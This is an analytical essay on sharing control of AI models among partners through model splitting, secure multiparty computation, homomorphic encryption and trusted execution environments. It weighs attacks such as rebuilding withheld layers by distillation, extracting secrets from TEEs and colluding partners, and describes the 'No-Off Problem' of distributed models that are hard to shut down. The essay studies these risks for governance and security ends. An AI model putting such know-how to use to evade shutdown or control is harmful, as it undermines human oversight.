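In the 2018 experiments, Rainbow was easier to rebuild with recordings of the trained agent's play, and an intact language model's answers similarly help to rebuild a damaged copy. Shrestha and colleagues gave the intact Llama about 50,000 general prompts and trained the damaged one on its replies. The damaged model kept 91.4% of its performance on the multiple-choice tests, 26 percentage points more than when it trained on the answers supplied with the prompts. With another set of about 90,000 prompts, the gain over supplied answers was 31 points on written tasks. A partner who holds most of a model and is also allowed to use the whole model is therefore better placed to rebuild it than an attacker who has only the training data.

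An attacker can also copy a model without holding any of its parameters. Long and colleagues list earlier work in which researchers imitated translation systems from their outputs and recovered one layer of commercial language models with a limited number of queries. UPMs do not address such copying, and no way of dividing the parameters could prevent it, since the attacker needs only the model's outputs. Joint owners have one advantage over a company that sells access to the public. Every query needs every partner's part of the model, so each partner can count the others' queries and refuse to process more. The limit is hard to choose because 90,000 queries is not many for a partner with an ordinary commercial use.

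## What joint control requires, and other ways to get it

Little research has followed up model splitting as a way to share control, and nobody seems to have tried it with partners who might seriously disagree. Many people split models for other reasons. Long describes Hivemind and Petals, two projects in which volunteers spread a network over many computers. Petals could produce up to six tokens per second from a language model with 70 billion parameters. But Hivemind lets anyone take the finished weights, so dividing the work gives its volunteers no control over the result.

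These projects do suggest that the overhead of splitting is manageable. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* estimates that it takes about the same resources as normal training. Slow connections add some overhead: Long reports that Ryabinin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters this way roughly 20% slower than centralized training. Communication also matters less as networks grow, because doubling the width of every layer doubles the activations that partners must send but roughly quadruples the arithmetic they do between transmissions.

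### Methods that hide every parameter

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) divides each number in the model into shares that are meaningless alone. Suppose a parameter is 5, Alice's share is 12 and Bob's is −7. To multiply the parameter by an input of 3, Alice computes 36, Bob computes −21, and the results add up to 15. Neither has seen the 5, and neither can get the answer without the other. Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder and requires the parties to exchange messages, which causes much of MPC's overhead.

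Bob's share of an MPC model wouldn't help him rebuild it, because the share consists only of random numbers. He would have to start from scratch, whereas under splitting he would already hold some of the trained layers. MPC's protection fails only if enough parties collude and add up their shares.

With homomorphic encryption (HE), the owners encrypt the parameters, and a computer runs the model without decrypting them. The answer is encrypted too. The owners can divide the decryption key so that they must all help to read an answer. This moves consent from running the model to reading its answers, since anyone with the encrypted model can run it without asking. The same key also decrypts the parameters, so if Bob submits an encrypted parameter and calls it an answer, Alice needs some way to check before she helps him decrypt it. HE also depends on a mathematical problem remaining too hard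 for anyone to solve.

In 2018, Martic and colleagues put the overhead at more than 1,000 times for HE and more than 24 times for MPC. On the same computers, a month of training would take about two years with MPC and more than 80 years with HE. Researchers have since made both methods faster, but Long and colleagues still rejected cryptographic solutions as requiring too much computation at scale when they designed a system for splitting language models.

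A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids most of this overhead because the chip decrypts the model and does ordinary arithmetic inside a protected area. Before handing over a portion of the key, each owner gets a signed statement from the chip identifying the program it is running. If it is the program they all agreed on, and that program processes queries only with the required approvals, nobody can use the model alone. Nvidia has offered this kind of protection on its data-center AI chips since the H100.

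The owners then have to trust the chip, its manufacturer and the program. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from TEEs by measuring things like timing and memory access, or by tampering with the hardware. Physical access is a particular problem in a joint project because the machines are usually housed by one of the partners the TEE is supposed to restrain. A successful attack can expose the whole model at once, with no retraining.

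| Method | How a party gives consent | What the protection depends on | Cost compared with normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Runs its own layers | Cost of retraining the missing part | About the same |
| MPC | Computes on its own shares | Parties not combining their shares | Over 24 times (2018) |
| HE | Helps to decrypt the answer | A hard mathematical problem; key holders not colluding | Over 1,000 times (2018) |
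| TEE | Sends the chip an approval | The chip, its maker and the agreed program | Usually slightly higher |

Splitting looks better in this table than it should. Its low cost buys protection that a determined partner can pay to remove.

### When one party refuses

If Alice refuses to run her layer, the harm to Bob depends on the cost of replacing it. Suppose the original training cost $100 million and replacing Alice's layer costs $40 million. Bob has little reason to pay her more than $40 million to cooperate, except to save time. If Bob refuses instead, Alice has to rebuild nearly the whole network, so he can demand more than twice as much, even though they have the same formal veto.

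With MPC or a divided HE key, if any party withholds its share, that share is worth the full cost of training to the others. This is fairer, but it also makes it easier for any one party to demand concessions in return for its share.

A veto only lets a party block use of the model. If Alice finds a dangerous flaw, she can immediately stop anyone from using the model, but she needs Bob's help to retrain it. She also can't make him run it for a purpose she considers valuable. Partners who want to direct a model as well as prevent its misuse need a separate agreement about what they will do when they disagree, because no method of dividing the parameters provides one.

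### When one party loses its part

Unanimous control is fragile. If Alice's only copy of her layer is destroyed, Bob loses the model as well, and the two of them face the same retraining problem as an attacker. The easier that problem is, the more easily they can recover the model. Under MPC, losing one party's shares can destroy the model completely.

Alice can keep backups, though each one is another copy a thief could steal. In the system that Long and colleagues propose, the parameters change, so an old backup would not work. Instead, several participants hold up-to-date copies of each part, so no single participant has a veto.

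The usual compromise is to require approval from *k* of *n* parties. For a secret key, there is an elegant way to do this. Let the key be 7 and draw the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Give three parties the heights of the line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line and read off its height at zero, which is 7. One party alone has a single point, and lines through that point can reach any height at zero. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, and curves when they need more than two approvals.)

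This works for the keys that protect a model under HE or in a TEE, and some forms of MPC use similar shares for the parameters themselves. The choice of *k* involves a direct trade-off. It takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block a decision, the project survives the loss of *n* − *k* shares, and any *k* parties can act without the rest. For five parties:

| Approvals needed | Refusals needed to block | Lost shares the project survives | Parties who can act without the rest |
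|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

### When some parties collude

Splitting is poorly suited to these thresholds. To let any three of five parties run a model, the five have to hold overlapping parts. One way is to cut the model into ten parts, one for each pair of parties, and give each part to everyone except that pair. Any three parties then have all ten parts between them, and any two are missing exactly one.

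But each party now holds six of the ten parts, and two colluding parties hold nine. If the parts are equal in size, these two need to replace only a tenth of the model to do without a third approval. Blagoev and colleagues' results suggest that this could take little compute in a language model, so requiring a third approval might add very little protection if the missing part came from the middle of the network. With a properly shared key, two of the five parties would learn nothing about the key.

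Splitting a model among many partners under a unanimity rule has a related weakness. If ten companies each hold a tenth of the layers, nine of them could combine their layers and replace the missing ones, cutting out the last company. The 2018 results are somewhat reassuring, since small layers were often as hard to replace as large ones, but nobody has tested an attack by such a coalition.

Collusion also has to succeed only once, because partners can reverse a vote but can't reliably get back a copy of the model that someone has already assembled. Joint control only protects the parties from each other, so it doesn't stop them from doing something harmful if they all agree to it. A regulator or another outside body can protect the public only if it holds a necessary share itself.

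### When they disagree about an answer

In Martic and colleagues' example, Bob's layers come last, so he sees the answer first. He can publish it, sell it or act on it, and Alice can only refuse to help with his next query. If the answer is a piece of software, it will keep working after she withdraws.

The other methods can at least control who reads an answer. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* describes secure enclaves, a type of TEE, in which the agreed software ensures that only the intended person can read the output. It proposes that companies use them to share control with a representative group of stakeholders, who would weigh the pros and cons of each use. These methods don't restrict what the recipient does with the answer, so the stakeholders have to decide in advance whether to trust that person.

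To decide well, the parties also need to know what they are approving. In the basic split, Alice supplies the data and Bob receives only activations, which may not reveal the question. Alice doesn't see the answer unless Bob sends it. This would make a rule such as "no military uses" hard to enforce. In a TEE, the agreed program could inspect each request before running it, but someone would still have to write a check that works.

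Bob might change the model without Alice's knowledge. If he has saved activations from her finished layer, he can use them to retrain his own layers, because that part of the backward pass doesn't require her. He still needs her to run the new model on new inputs, but she would be approving the use of a model she has never tested. Requiring consent to every backward pass therefore doesn't always give both parties control over changes.

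Alice could ask Bob to prove that he is using the agreed parameters. Long wrote in 2024 that no effective method of proving such computations existed for the largest models. One difficulty is that the same layer can give slightly different results on the same data because of rounding and the order of operations. Long suggests taking a deposit from each participant, repeating a random sample of their calculations, and keeping the deposit if the results differ too much. That could work in a network where several participants hold the same layers, but it wouldn't help Alice, who can't repeat Bob's calculations without his parameters.

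### A model that nobody can switch off

Long argues that large networks of paid participants would make advanced AI safer overall. Today a few companies decide how the leading models behave. If most students learn from AI tutors built on those models, for example, these companies will shape what students believe about politics and economics. With shared ownership, smaller countries would have a say without having to build their own data centers. Long also expects shared ownership to weaken the race between companies, because the largest models would require cooperation. And since nobody would have the full weights, Long expects it to be harder for individuals to remove a model's safeguards.

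Some of this is plausible, but it depends heavily on how the participants make decisions, and Long doesn't specify a voting system. Participants would earn credentials in proportion to the computing power they contribute, and could transfer them to others. These credentials give the holder a right to use the model, which is different from a right to stop others from using it. They could also become concentrated among a few people. Long acknowledges that those with more computing power would have more influence.

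Publishing a model's design and training data would not remove the entire risk of hidden dangerous behavior, although Long claims it would. People can know exactly what went into a model and still not know what it learned. Inspecting the parameters might help, but Long and colleagues concede that their method prevents people from inspecting or disabling a model's weights, and that it could help those who want to run harmful AI services without fear of a takedown. They propose that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behavior, enforce rules on its use and publish measurements. These suggestions are sensible, but Long and colleagues have not tested them, and the monitors would be earning money from the model.

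Long calls the difficulty of shutting down such a model the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of this approach. A few people can cut the power to a data center, but a model spread over a large network keeps running as long as enough computers remain to hold all its parts. Participants who profit from it will be reluctant to leave, and newcomers may replace those who do. The network could also be very large. Long estimates that Bitcoin mining, which also pays people to contribute computing power, drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times what the chips Meta planned to buy would have used.

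A simple calculation shows how much difference the copies make. Take a model in 20 parts with 10 copies of each, every copy on its own computer. The model stops only if all 10 copies of some part disappear. If each part has *R* copies, there are *S* parts, and each computer leaves with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − *q*^*R*)^*S*.

The chance of stopping the model is only about 2% if half the computers leave, and about 90% if 80% leave. Long's statement that all participants must withdraw is therefore a little too strong, but a large majority might not be enough. Even if one part did disappear, the remaining participants could try to retrain it, as an attacker would.

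Long mentions an emergency measure in which outsiders join a training run and deliberately contribute bad updates. This would work only if the checks on participants' work were imperfect, so the better a network becomes at catching cheats, the harder it is to stop from outside. It would also have no effect on a model that has already been trained. Otherwise, Long writes, the only option left may be something like physically cutting communications.

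The two-party split has the opposite problem, since either Alice or Bob can switch the model off. The No-Off Problem comes from the copying, together with payments that keep people in the network. A group that wanted both spare copies and a reliable off switch could divide a key among a few trustees and have TEEs run the model only with a fresh approval from each trustee every day. Any trustee could then stop the model by withholding approval. But the model would also stop if a trustee lost their share of the key, and the arrangement would depend on the security of the chips.

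### Who might want which arrangement

Different projects would need different rules. Investors who pool their money, one of the uses that Bluemke and colleagues discuss, would probably prefer a majority vote, so that no single investor can block the rest. An outside body that checks whether a company is obeying the law needs a veto, because the company and its partners could outvote it if it had only one vote among many. Rival governments in a joint research project would probably insist on unanimity. They are also the partners most able to pay for retraining, so splitting alone would suit them poorly.

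Most of these arrangements have not been put into practice. Companies can already buy chips with TEEs, and volunteers have trained and run split models over the internet, but the stakeholder group that OpenMined describes is only a proposal.
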